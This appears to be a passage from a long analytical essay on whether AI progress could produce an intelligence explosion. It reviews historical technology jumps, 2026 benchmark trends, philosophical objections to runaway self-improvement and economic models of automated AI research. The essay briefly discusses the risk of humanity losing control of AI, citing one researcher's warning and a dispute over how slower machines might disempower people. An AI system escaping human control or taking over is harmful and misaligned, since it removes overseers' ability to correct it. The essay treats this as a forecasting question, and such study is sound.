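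The base rate depends on whether it is measured per year or per data point. An average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump each year, or about 1% per decade. But 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, so a trend with twenty new data points in a decade would have about a 25% chance of at least one. The rate per data point matters for AI benchmarks, which often get several new records a year. Both rates should be too high for technology in general because of how the researchers chose the trends, though the yearly rate also includes long early periods with poor data.

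Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the curve fitted to earlier progress. The steamship Great Eastern, which first sailed in 1859, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) notes that the size of British warships followed something closer to a hyperbola, which was heading for infinity in the late 1860s. On that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. It lost money, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

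People could have predicted some of the jumps. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. The first nonstop crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner's, so the record for crossing speed jumped even though aircraft speeds had risen steadily for years. Intercontinental missiles made a similar jump in 1957. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have seen it coming, since a missile must go very fast to cross an ocean.

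Nuclear weapons were much harder to foresee. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per kilogram had risen from about half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. In 1945 it reached about 4,500 times that of TNT. The bomb relied on a recently discovered physical process, and by the time scientists understood that it was possible, it was worth a huge effort to build. AI could follow either pattern. People may get a warning if the last obstacle to automated research is something they already measure, such as how long a system can work without a serious mistake, but they would get much less warning if the breakthrough came from an unexpected idea.

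The study included two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition errors, and neither jumped by ten years' worth of progress. But ten years of AI progress is now an enormous amount. A system that suddenly delivered two years' progress could be very dangerous, yet that jump would be too small to count even among the study's smaller ones.

### Two measurements of recent AI

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score was 142.3 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Astra, the best score rose at about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch gives for the recent trend, with no sign of a jump. Epoch did report in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that scores rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Grace found that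 sharp changes in growth rate usually come with jumps, but this change came without an obvious one.

ARC-AGI-3 gives a very different impression. It tests whether an AI system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, and people can solve all of the games. The table shows the best scores from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. The last column treats each score as a chance of success, which is a rough approximation.

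| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 1 to 199 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 1 to 2.3 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.7 to 1 |

A steady improvement in ability can produce a leap like this. Suppose a game takes twenty steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 77% of the time will finish only about 0.5% of games. If it gets each step right 97.7% of the time, it will finish 63%. The odds in the table also rose fairly steadily, by a factor of about three a month until July and slightly less after that. However, three scores from two companies are too few to establish a trend.

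A sharp rise on one test barely moves an index made from many, especially if scores on the others are improving slowly. People also tend to design new tests around things that current systems can't do, so scores start near zero and may rise steeply once systems become capable enough. Under AI Impacts' rules, the rise on ARC-AGI-3 couldn't count as a robust discontinuity because the test was new and had no earlier trend for comparison.

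A score can also rise sharply without a new model, because it depends on how the model is run. The 62.7% figure comes from the foundation's standard software, so it is the best one to compare with earlier scores. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation also reports 99.9% for the same model on the same day, using features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's working memory.

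The smooth index is good evidence that AI had not made a broad jump by September 2026. It is weaker evidence that AI's effects will be smooth, because those may depend on one ability crossing a threshold, as the transatlantic speed record depended on the range of aircraft. If that ability is doing AI research without human help, an average over many tests could easily hide the change.

### Gradual does not mean safe

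People have often found slow takeoff reassuring because it should give them time to notice and fix problems. A steady rise of 15 points a year is gradual compared with the earlier trend, but it may still be too fast for safety researchers and governments to do so.

Christiano had long believed that takeoff would be relatively gradual and that people would make AI safe. But in September 2026, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he warned of a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and said that most people could die. He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the risks.

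This is one expert's judgment, given without a probability, and Semafor doesn't report whether he had also changed his mind about the speed of takeoff. But world output is nowhere near doubling in four years, so if he is right about the near term, people could lose control of AI before the economic sign he proposed in 2018 appears.

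## 2011 to 2025: philosophical objections to an intelligence explosion

Arguments about the speed of takeoff treat intelligence as something a machine can keep getting more of. Kevin Kelly, who had disputed Kurzweil's "knee", rejected that idea in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on The Technium. He pointed out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and a gorilla by intelligence, because each is good at different things. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* similarly argues that any reduction of general intelligence to a single number is arbitrary. On this view, AI systems are likely to combine superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make.

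Kelly is right about animals, but a machine that beat people at every kind of thinking would be smarter on any scale. He replies that no such machine will exist, because engineers always face trade-offs and a mind that does everything can't match specialised ones. But trade-offs apply within fixed resources. A company can give one system far more computing than a brain has, and let it use specialised programs as a person uses a calculator. An explosion also doesn't require superiority at everything. Chalmers's version needs only an ability, G, that amplifies itself and increases something important, H, as it grows.

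The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, set aside the problem of measurement. He expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years but doubted that their intelligence would then grow at a runaway pace. He asked why such growth should begin at human intelligence, which is one point on a spectrum from cockroaches upwards. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answered that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute anything a computer can. But a cheap laptop with unlimited memory could do the same, and nobody expects a laptop to start an intelligence explosion. A better answer is that people do the AI research now, so a machine that matches them at it can join the work, and its owners can copy it.

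Walsh also distinguished being good at a task from being good at improving one's own ability to do it. Speech recognition had improved greatly, but the systems had not improved their own learning method. The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a free lunch* quotes a related point from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, that people with an IQ of 160 have never raised anyone else's from 70 to 100. But engineers can copy and edit software, while nobody can rewrite a brain. Yampolskiy thought Walsh's distinction was probably the strongest of his objections. The distinction shows that skill at most tasks won't start an explosion, but a machine could also become good at AI research.

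Yampolskiy replied to Walsh that diminishing returns can still add up to infinity, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. This is true but doesn't help his case much, because the growth is so slow. If the first gain is 10%, as in the earlier example, and later gains shrink like this, a machine's intelligence takes about 620 generations to double.

### Chollet and the rest of civilisation

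François Chollet, the software engineer who created Keras, a tool for building neural networks, made a broader objection in 2017. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so a designer cannot increase it by improving the brain alone. Children who grow up in the wild never acquire language, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He thought that what people call human intelligence is mostly in books, tools and institutions, so he expected better AI to speed up civilisation's existing progress without changing its character. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", the ability to solve problems with tools.

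Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem as proof that general intelligence doesn't exist. The theorem shows that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it trivial. It gives equal weight to worlds in which the past doesn't help predict the future, where a coin that has come up heads a thousand times is as likely as ever to come up tails.

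Yudkowsky illustrated this with a rule due to Laplace. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss this probability of heads:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads in a row, the rule gives a 5/6 chance of heads on the next flip, and after a thousand it gives 99.9%. It can learn any bias a coin might have, so it is more general than a rule that always gives 73%. But it misses simple patterns. If heads and tails alternate perfectly, it stays near 50%, while a person would soon predict each flip. A method can therefore be much more general than another without being good at everything, and an intelligence explosion requires only that greater generality.

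Yudkowsky accepted that a mind needs some experience of its environment, but denied that it must need a lot. In 2017, the program AlphaGo Zero learned Go in three days by playing against itself and became far better than any person, without drawing on the long human tradition of play. This refutes the idea that human culture is always necessary. However, Go is an unusually favourable case because a computer can simulate it perfectly and determine the winner at once, which isn't true of biology or most engineering.

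Kelly calls ignoring this difference "thinkism". He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider, and that no amount of thought makes a cell age faster. Much AI research relies on experiments that run on computers and need no living cells, but a large training run can still take weeks or months.

Chollet also pointed out that people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, so the range among humans is a poor guide to what larger differences could do. Similarly, the smartest chimpanzee's failure to build rockets doesn't show that people can't. This reply seems right. It also answers Kelly's question of why humans might not already be at the maximum level of intelligence, since they might be, but nothing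 about human brains suggests it.

Chollet's best evidence was that science seems to advance at a steady pace even though the resources devoted to it keep growing. He thought physics had made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent history but blamed the lack of acceleration on human bureaucracy. In *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but argued that science has been accelerating, because each advance supplies tools for the next. The disagreement is hard to settle because none of them had a unit for measuring scientific progress.

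Chollet went too far when he wrote that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice. One of his own examples is investment, and money at a fixed rate of interest grows exponentially. The world economy has also done so for long periods.

Chollet has since concentrated on measuring intelligence. In 2019 he defined it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. He designed the ARC puzzles to test this, and *on the dwarkesh chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling to* describes a later prize of about $1 million for solving them. Willison quotes Chollet as saying that the first version was the most basic test possible, and that failing it showed an almost total inability to adapt. AI systems later solved that version and have improved quickly on the third, ARC-AGI-3. This weakens any claim that AI can only repeat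 what it has memorised. It doesn't affect his argument about civilisation, since a system can learn new games efficiently and still have to wait for experiments and factories.

### Thorstad's hypothesis and his standard of proof

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants much of what Kelly and Chollet deny. For the sake of argument, he accepts that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes only the growth in machine intelligence that is supposed to follow.

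He divides a singularity hypothesis into three claims: some quantity exists, its growth accelerates, and the result is a break in human history. In the version he attacks, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving machines, which grows exponentially or faster until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person and control humanity's future. This growth would have to be sustained, since a thousandfold rise would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years even if intelligence doubled every two years.

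Thorstad calls this an extraordinary claim, meaning one that starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence to become credible. The lower the initial probability, the stronger the evidence must be. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis odds of 1 to 999, then finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The odds become 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%. Someone who started at 1 to 19 would end at 10 to 19, or about 34%.

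Thorstad doesn't give a starting probability. No known mind has grown a thousandfold by redesigning itself, which favours a low one. But on Hanson's reading of economic history, growth has sped up more than a hundredfold several times, so large accelerations have precedents. Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is most reasonable for growth that continues through many orders of magnitude. The claim that AI research will go several times as fast for a few years is much less extraordinary.

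### Ideas, bottlenecks and chips

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they got less than one. Spending on agricultural research in rich countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

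He anticipates the reply that AI researchers would be better at fishing. They might be, since each could hold far more knowledge than one person, but he answers that the pond would still empty because the problem is hard no matter who works on it. This is correct, but it leaves out how many researchers are fishing. If each catch takes twice as long but three times as many researchers are fishing, the total catch still rises by half. Harder ideas therefore prevent an explosion only if the difficulty rises faster than AI can add research effort, and economists have tried to compare the two rates.

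His next reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and one-tenth can't, the whole can never go more than ten times as fast. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, but had no faster experiments in physics or biology, AI progress might go 50 times as fast. By the same arithmetic, that guess implies only about 2% of the work wouldn't speed up. If the true share were 20%, progress would go only about five times as fast.

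Thorstad sometimes writes that one bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion. His example doesn't support this, because a tenfold speed-up would still compress ten years of research into one. Bottlenecks do make the faster scenarios much less plausible, particularly those that take hours or weeks, since somebody has to mine materials, build factories and supply electricity.

He also argues from the physical limits of chips. The best transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, so engineers could shrink them at most tenfold in each direction, which would fit a hundred times as many on a flat chip. That is fewer than seven doublings, or about thirteen years at the old pace of Moore's law. Heat and the cost of factories may stop them sooner. But this limits only one route to more computing, since companies can also buy more chips, design them differently or write better software.

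### When performance follows the logarithm of computing

Thorstad's last reason is probably his most important. He cites a study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. In each field, computing power grew exponentially but performance rose only linearly. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and that few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

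In an invented example, a system gains one point of performance whenever its computing power doubles. It starts with 10 points and doubles its computing once a year. The last two columns add feedback, so that a system with twice the performance doubles its computing twice as often.

| Year | Computing | Performance | Computing with feedback | Performance with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
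| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 150,000 | 27 |
| 20 | 1 million | 30 | 2 × 10^19 | 74 |
| 30 | 1 billion | 40 | 3 × 10^57 | 201 |

Without feedback, performance takes ten years to double and another twenty to double again, so, as Thorstad says, its percentage growth keeps falling. With feedback, performance grows by a steady 10.5% a year. Intelligence can therefore grow exponentially despite logarithmic returns, but only if computing grows at a pace that soon becomes absurd.

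Kurzweil has accepted something close to this view. When Kelly asked him for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, he replied that AI improves by levels, and that each new level takes exponentially more computing and complexity, so the levels arrive "linearly". Kelly took this as almost the opposite of an explosion.

The argument depends heavily on the unit, however. Thorstad's evidence for chess and Go uses Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means about 100 to 1. Walsh had made the general point that exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Conversely, a program whose Elo rating rises in a straight line multiplies its odds of beating a fixed earlier version by the same factor every year.

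Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that consistently rises exponentially, and wrote that nobody had done so. METR's time horizon, which appeared after his paper, is a good candidate. It measures only certain software tasks, and doubling the length of the tasks a system can complete may not double its ability to design its successor. But it shows that "at best linear" was too strong a general description of AI progress.

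### What the laws of physics rule out

The feedback columns in the table must stop somewhere. Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of matter is about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Suppose a one-kilogram computer starts at 10^16, Kurzweil's cautious estimate for a brain. It can double about 115 times before it reaches the limit, and would do so in the twenty-sixth year with feedback, or after 115 years without it. Performance would end at about 125 points either way, only 12.5 times where it started. If performance really does follow the logarithm of computing, then, physics makes it hard for one machine to become orders of magnitude more intelligent, though more matter would add some points. (The 12.5 depends on where the scale puts zero.)

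If performance rises in proportion to computing, the same limit leaves huge room for improvement. A one-kilogram computer running at a trillionth of a trillionth of Lloyd's limit could do the work of fifty billion brains. Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy to treat something as harmless because it is bounded. He gives the example of a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but would still kill someone in a fireproof suit.

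Kelly's argument that nothing physical is infinite rules out infinite intelligence, which hardly anyone predicts, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. An explosion could transform the world and then level off in an S-curve, with physics determining only the level at which it stops. Nearer limits, such as the supply of electricity, have more influence on its speed.

Walsh also points to mathematical limits. Some problems have no general solution method, and others get harder so fast as they grow that extra computing power barely helps. If each added item doubles a problem's difficulty, a million times the computing power handles only about 20 more items. People face the same limits but still invented computers. Yampolskiy replied that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve impossible problems, because there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty.

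### How he faults Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad objects that Turing is a single example and that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers. The proportionality thesis requires intelligence and design ability to increase together, and Turing's case suggests that they don't always. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it has less force against Chalmers's version with G, where the ability that grows can simply be the ability to design intelligent systems.

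Thorstad finds some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance plausible but too weak, such as gains from better hardware or from reading the Library of Congress. He notes that humanity already has that library and has made only limited progress with it. He thinks other reasons just restate the hope for an explosion, such as the idea that one missing insight separates present software from superintelligence. These criticisms seem right, because Bostrom described ways progress could be fast but gave little evidence that it would stay fast.

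Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom's use of computing history is less successful. He points out that the research needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and infers that hardware recalcitrance was rising. But recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one unit of capacity, not to double it. With a doubling every two years, capacity grew about three-million-fold over that period, so the effort needed for each extra unit fell by a factor of about 165,000.

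Correcting for the extra effort lowers Bostrom's exponent p from 2 to about 1.8, and growth at that exponent still reaches infinity on a finite date. This assumes, as Bostrom did, that intelligence and the machine's design effort both grow in proportion to capacity. Thorstad's conclusion follows only if intelligence rises with the logarithm of hardware, because each unit of intelligence then requires a full doubling of hardware. His objection to Bostrom therefore depends almost entirely on his last reason and on the choice of unit for intelligence.

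### Replies to Thorstad

*Rebooting the singularity*, which responds to recent sceptics, assumes that the amount of research AI can do is roughly proportional to the computing power available. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that AI accuracy improves only linearly as computing power grows exponentially. One of the authors replied that this describes a single system working on a single task. A company with more computing power can also run more copies, each on a different task.

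He imagined a gifted researcher called Ava. A laboratory that could copy her would keep getting researchers of the same quality, whereas one that hired more people would have to choose from weaker and weaker candidates. The critic accepted that a few copies would help, but thought a company full of Avas would share all her blind spots.

This exchange reveals a gap in Thorstad's evidence, because his chess and weather programs show how well one system does with more computing but not how much research many systems could do together. The work of many copies doesn't simply add up, however. Yudkowsky recalls that Garry Kasparov, then the best chess player in the world, beat thousands of people who played jointly against him over the Internet. Yudkowsky used the game to show that one better mind can defeat many, and he attributed the group's loss to the slowness of human speech. AI systems could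 communicate faster, but the game is still a reason not to assume that a thousand copies would make a thousand times as much progress as one.

Thorstad had already answered two other objections in the paper itself. One concerns scaling laws, the regular patterns by which a model's errors fall as its size, data and computing power grow. He replied that the gains are smaller than Chalmers's argument needs, and that most researchers in that field doubt current trends will last. The other is that AI might gain abilities in sudden jumps. He agreed that such jumps occur, but said somebody still had to show why a series of them would lead to superintelligence.

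*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a middle position, judging the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but finding it credible that recursive self-improvement could change AI systems' abilities enough, and quickly enough, to matter for safety. Thorstad says that anyone who gives up the stronger hypothesis has more to explain, including how slower and less powerful machines could permanently disempower humanity. That is a reasonable demand, though a gradual takeoff might have this result if people handed over control one step at a time.

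### The comparison with religion

Critics have often compared belief in the singularity with belief in the end of the world. In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), the British philosopher John Gray treated Kurzweil's hopes as another attempt to escape death, with science replacing magic. Others call the singularity "the Rapture of the nerds", after the Christian belief that the faithful will rise to heaven in the last days. The resemblance is real, since Kurzweil's version has a date, a sudden transformation, an end to ageing and a universe that wakes up.

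Kelly prefers the comparison with cargo cults. During the Second World War, aircraft brought goods to remote Pacific islands, and when the flights stopped, some islanders prayed for the aircraft to return. He imagines people waiting for decades in the same way for a superhuman AI. However, the islanders were right that aircraft existed and carried cargo. They could have discovered their mistake about what would bring the aircraft back only by learning how the war worked.

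Likewise, people may believe in the singularity because they fear death, and the belief may still be true. Finding out requires examining evidence such as growth rates and bottlenecks. The comparison also fits Kurzweil much better than Walsh, who expected superhuman machines but no explosion, or Solomonoff, who distrusted the infinity in his own prediction. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, separates "pulp" singularities, which he says are not scientific hypotheses, from arguments that deserve an answer.

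Motives matter when someone asks to be trusted, but they don't affect a calculation that other people can check. A forecaster who hopes to live forever has a reason to choose an early date, so his unsupported judgment deserves less weight. Companies that profit from excitement about AI are also biased, as are critics who have spent years denying that anything important will happen.

### A burden of proof

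Only Chollet claimed in his title that an intelligence explosion is impossible, and his arguments don't prove it. Most of them would also imply that humans couldn't become much more capable than chimpanzees, who likewise depend on their bodies and surroundings. Thorstad says his reasons for doubt don't make the singularity physically impossible. They place the burden of proof on its defenders, and he thinks Chalmers and Bostrom failed to meet it.

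He is right on the evidence those two offered, which included no measurements of the returns to AI research. But some claims need more evidence than others. A thousandfold rise in intelligence within weeks would require every major bottleneck to be overcome at once. AI research could go five or ten times as fast for a few years if most of the work sped up, even if a good part of it stayed slow.

How much proof people need also depends on what they plan to do. Kelly puts the chance of a singularity above zero and compares it to an asteroid strike, which is worth some preparation but shouldn't govern the rest of policy. That advice is sensible if the risk is known to be tiny. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting them, but Kelly had no comparable way to estimate the chance of an intelligence explosion.

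## 2015 to 2026: economic models of self-improving research

Thorstad complained that defenders of the intelligence explosion had no measurements, but economists had already begun to look for some. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus defined "singularity" as a point after which economic growth accelerates sharply. He asked what the data should look like as that point approached, and searched the US national accounts for those signs.

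He starts by observing that fast computers don't by themselves make an economy grow fast. People still need food, and most production needs labour, energy and materials as well as information. Whether faster computers speed up growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one thing can replace another. If it is above 1, buyers spend a larger share of their money on information as it gets cheaper, so the fastest-improving part of the economy takes over. If it is below 1, information's share of spending shrinks as its price falls, and the slower-improving parts hold growth back. If it is exactly 1, the shares stay the same.

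In his main simulation, the labour force stays constant, information capital (such as computers and software) improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1.25. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also rise, by 200% a year in year 80, but workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero.

Nordhaus derived seven signs of such an approach and checked each against US data.

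| Sign | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | Their share slipped slightly | Negative |
| Productivity growth accelerates | Average of 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, drifting down | Negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at a rising rate | 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% | Negative |
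| Capital grows much faster than output | The ratio fell slowly | Negative |
| Information capital takes a rising share of all capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wage growth accelerates | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, then 1.1% | Negative |

Even the two positive results put a singularity far in the future. Nordhaus counted growth of 20% a year as a singularity, and growth in his simulation passes that rate when capital takes about 80% of income. If the trend since 2000 continued, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to reach the level required.

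Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, has argued that official statistics miss much of the productivity growth coming out of Silicon Valley. This mismeasurement could have distorted some of the tests. But the two positive tests depend mostly on what people spend, not on how statisticians adjust prices for quality, and they showed very slow movement.

Nordhaus's projections are weaker than his tests because they extend past trends at a steady pace, although his own model predicts that growth will accelerate. His data also end before the AI investment boom. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. The test on information capital should therefore be repeated with newer data.

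A bigger limitation is that Nordhaus's model contains no self-improving research. Information capital improves by a fixed 10% a year, and growth accelerates only because the economy uses more and more of it. Hanson points out in his blog post *Failed Singularity Model* that the rate of innovation in the model never changes. Nordhaus therefore tested whether computers were taking over the economy, and found that by about 2014 they mostly weren't. An AI company whose systems were speeding up its own research could have had almost no effect on his figures.

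### How fast ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. Their work is the source of Thorstad's figure for chips, an eighteenfold rise between 1971 and 2014 in the research needed for each doubling. Research productivity for chips therefore fell by almost 7% a year, halving roughly every ten years. For the US economy as a whole, they found that research productivity halved every thirteen years.

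An intelligence explosion depends, however, on how many times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort, a number economists call r. An eighteenfold rise in effort is about 4.2 doublings. Over the same 43 years, chip capacity doubled about 21.5 times, so r for chips was about 5. For the whole US economy, r was only about 0.3, based on figures from Bloom and his colleagues. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but each doubling of effort produced far more progress in chips.

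### When research that improves itself speeds up

The standard model of this comes from a 1995 paper by Jones. Let A be the level of a technology and R the research effort going into it. Then

(dA/dt)/A = k·R^λ·A^(−β)

The left-hand side is the percentage growth rate of the technology, and k is a constant. The exponent λ is usually 1 or less, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements get as the technology advances. If R stays fixed, A^(−β) shrinks as A rises, so growth slows. Steady growth therefore needs a steadily growing number of researchers, which is what Bloom and his colleagues observed.

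Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and let A be the efficiency of their software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

(dA/dt)/A = k·A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises with A only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. In the basic growth equation, p is 1 + λ − β, so any r above 1 makes p greater than 1, and A reaches infinity on a finite date.

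The next table starts with a first doubling that takes 12 months and sets λ to 1.

| β | r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 93 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | never |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 14.3 months | 57 months | 24.6 years | never |

In the top row, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take a total of 93 months. In the bottom row, each takes 1.19 times as long as the one before. An r below 1, as in this row, rules out an explosion, but the software still becomes a thousand times as efficient within 25 years without any human researchers or additional chips.

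The value of r also doesn't determine how fast growth is at the start. If automation suddenly made research effort ten times as large, and λ were 1, every time in the table would shrink to a tenth. The ten doublings in the bottom row would then take about two and a half years in total, even though each takes longer than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly distinguishes fast progress from progress that amplifies itself. In its model, amplification can also begin before any acceleration is visible, because few measurements of AI progress are precise enough to distinguish a doubling time of 12 months from one of 10.4, as in the top row.

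### Estimates of r for AI software

Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, published the best-known estimates in 2025. Daniel Eth and Davidson argued that r for AI software was quite possibly above 1. In a follow-up, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. If probability is spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that r is above 1 is about 58%. Davidson and Houlden guessed that full automation of AI research had about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

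The range is so wide because software efficiency and research effort are both hard to measure. When both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that research effort, counting both staff and computing, has roughly tripled every year. They also collect several estimates of software progress. The table's values of r are calculated from these estimates, except for the value of 1, which is the paper's own.

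| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Initial training of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Initial training, an earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| The whole process of building a model | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| The whole process, another estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

Published estimates of the same basic quantity therefore fall on both sides of the critical value. The denominator, growth in research effort, may also be changing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for its own coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and software progress hasn't sped up to match, r is lower than the table suggests.

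These estimates also come from a period when the number of researchers and the supply of chips grew together. An explosion driven by software alone would have to continue with roughly the existing supply of chips.

### Whether computing for experiments is a bottleneck

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power for the final training of its products and most of the rest for experiments. Even if automation provided a million more researchers, they could spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

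How much this matters depends again on an elasticity of substitution, this time between research labour and computing. Suppose the two contribute equally at the start, and automation then supplies a thousand times as much labour while computing stays fixed. (The calculation uses the standard economic formula for combining two inputs.)

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
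|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | no change |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 32 times | none |
| 2.6 | about 330 times | none |

Below 1, adding AI researchers can speed up research only up to a limit. The limit is low at 0.5, but at 0.8 research could still become many times faster before reaching it.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing from a decade of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they counted the computing power available for experiments, they got about 2.6, which would mean that labour replaces computing easily. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the leading models, they got about −0.1, effectively zero. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

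The two versions reflect a disagreement about whether researchers can test ideas on small models. If they can, more efficient software reduces the computing needed for each test, so the same chips can run more tests and computing should be only a mild constraint. But if an idea can be tested only at the size of the newest models, the tests grow as fast as the models do.

An elasticity of exactly 1 imposes no ceiling but still makes an explosion harder. If labour accounts for a share s of research effort, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort by a factor of only 2^s, and growth accelerates only if r × s is above 1. One study found that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If s is a third, r has to be above 3, close to the top of Forethought's range. This is a pessimistic case because it assumes that better software doesn't make experiments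 cheaper.

A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues raises a related problem. They found that most past software progress helped large training runs much more than small ones. An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues shows what this could mean in an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here T is the computing power used for training. Once A passes T, better software adds nothing until more computers are built. But the same appendix suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected runs to grow. If chips were scarce for long, researchers could look for methods that work well on small runs, as university laboratories already do.

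### When several technologies improve one another

AI companies need chips and money as well as software, and AI could help produce all three. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a condition for explosive growth in a network of technologies in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

The entries in this invented example with two technologies show how much faster each one improves when either is 1% more advanced.

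| | Software is 1% more advanced | Chips are 1% more advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Software improvements arrive faster by | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Chip improvements arrive faster by | 0.3% | 0.8% |

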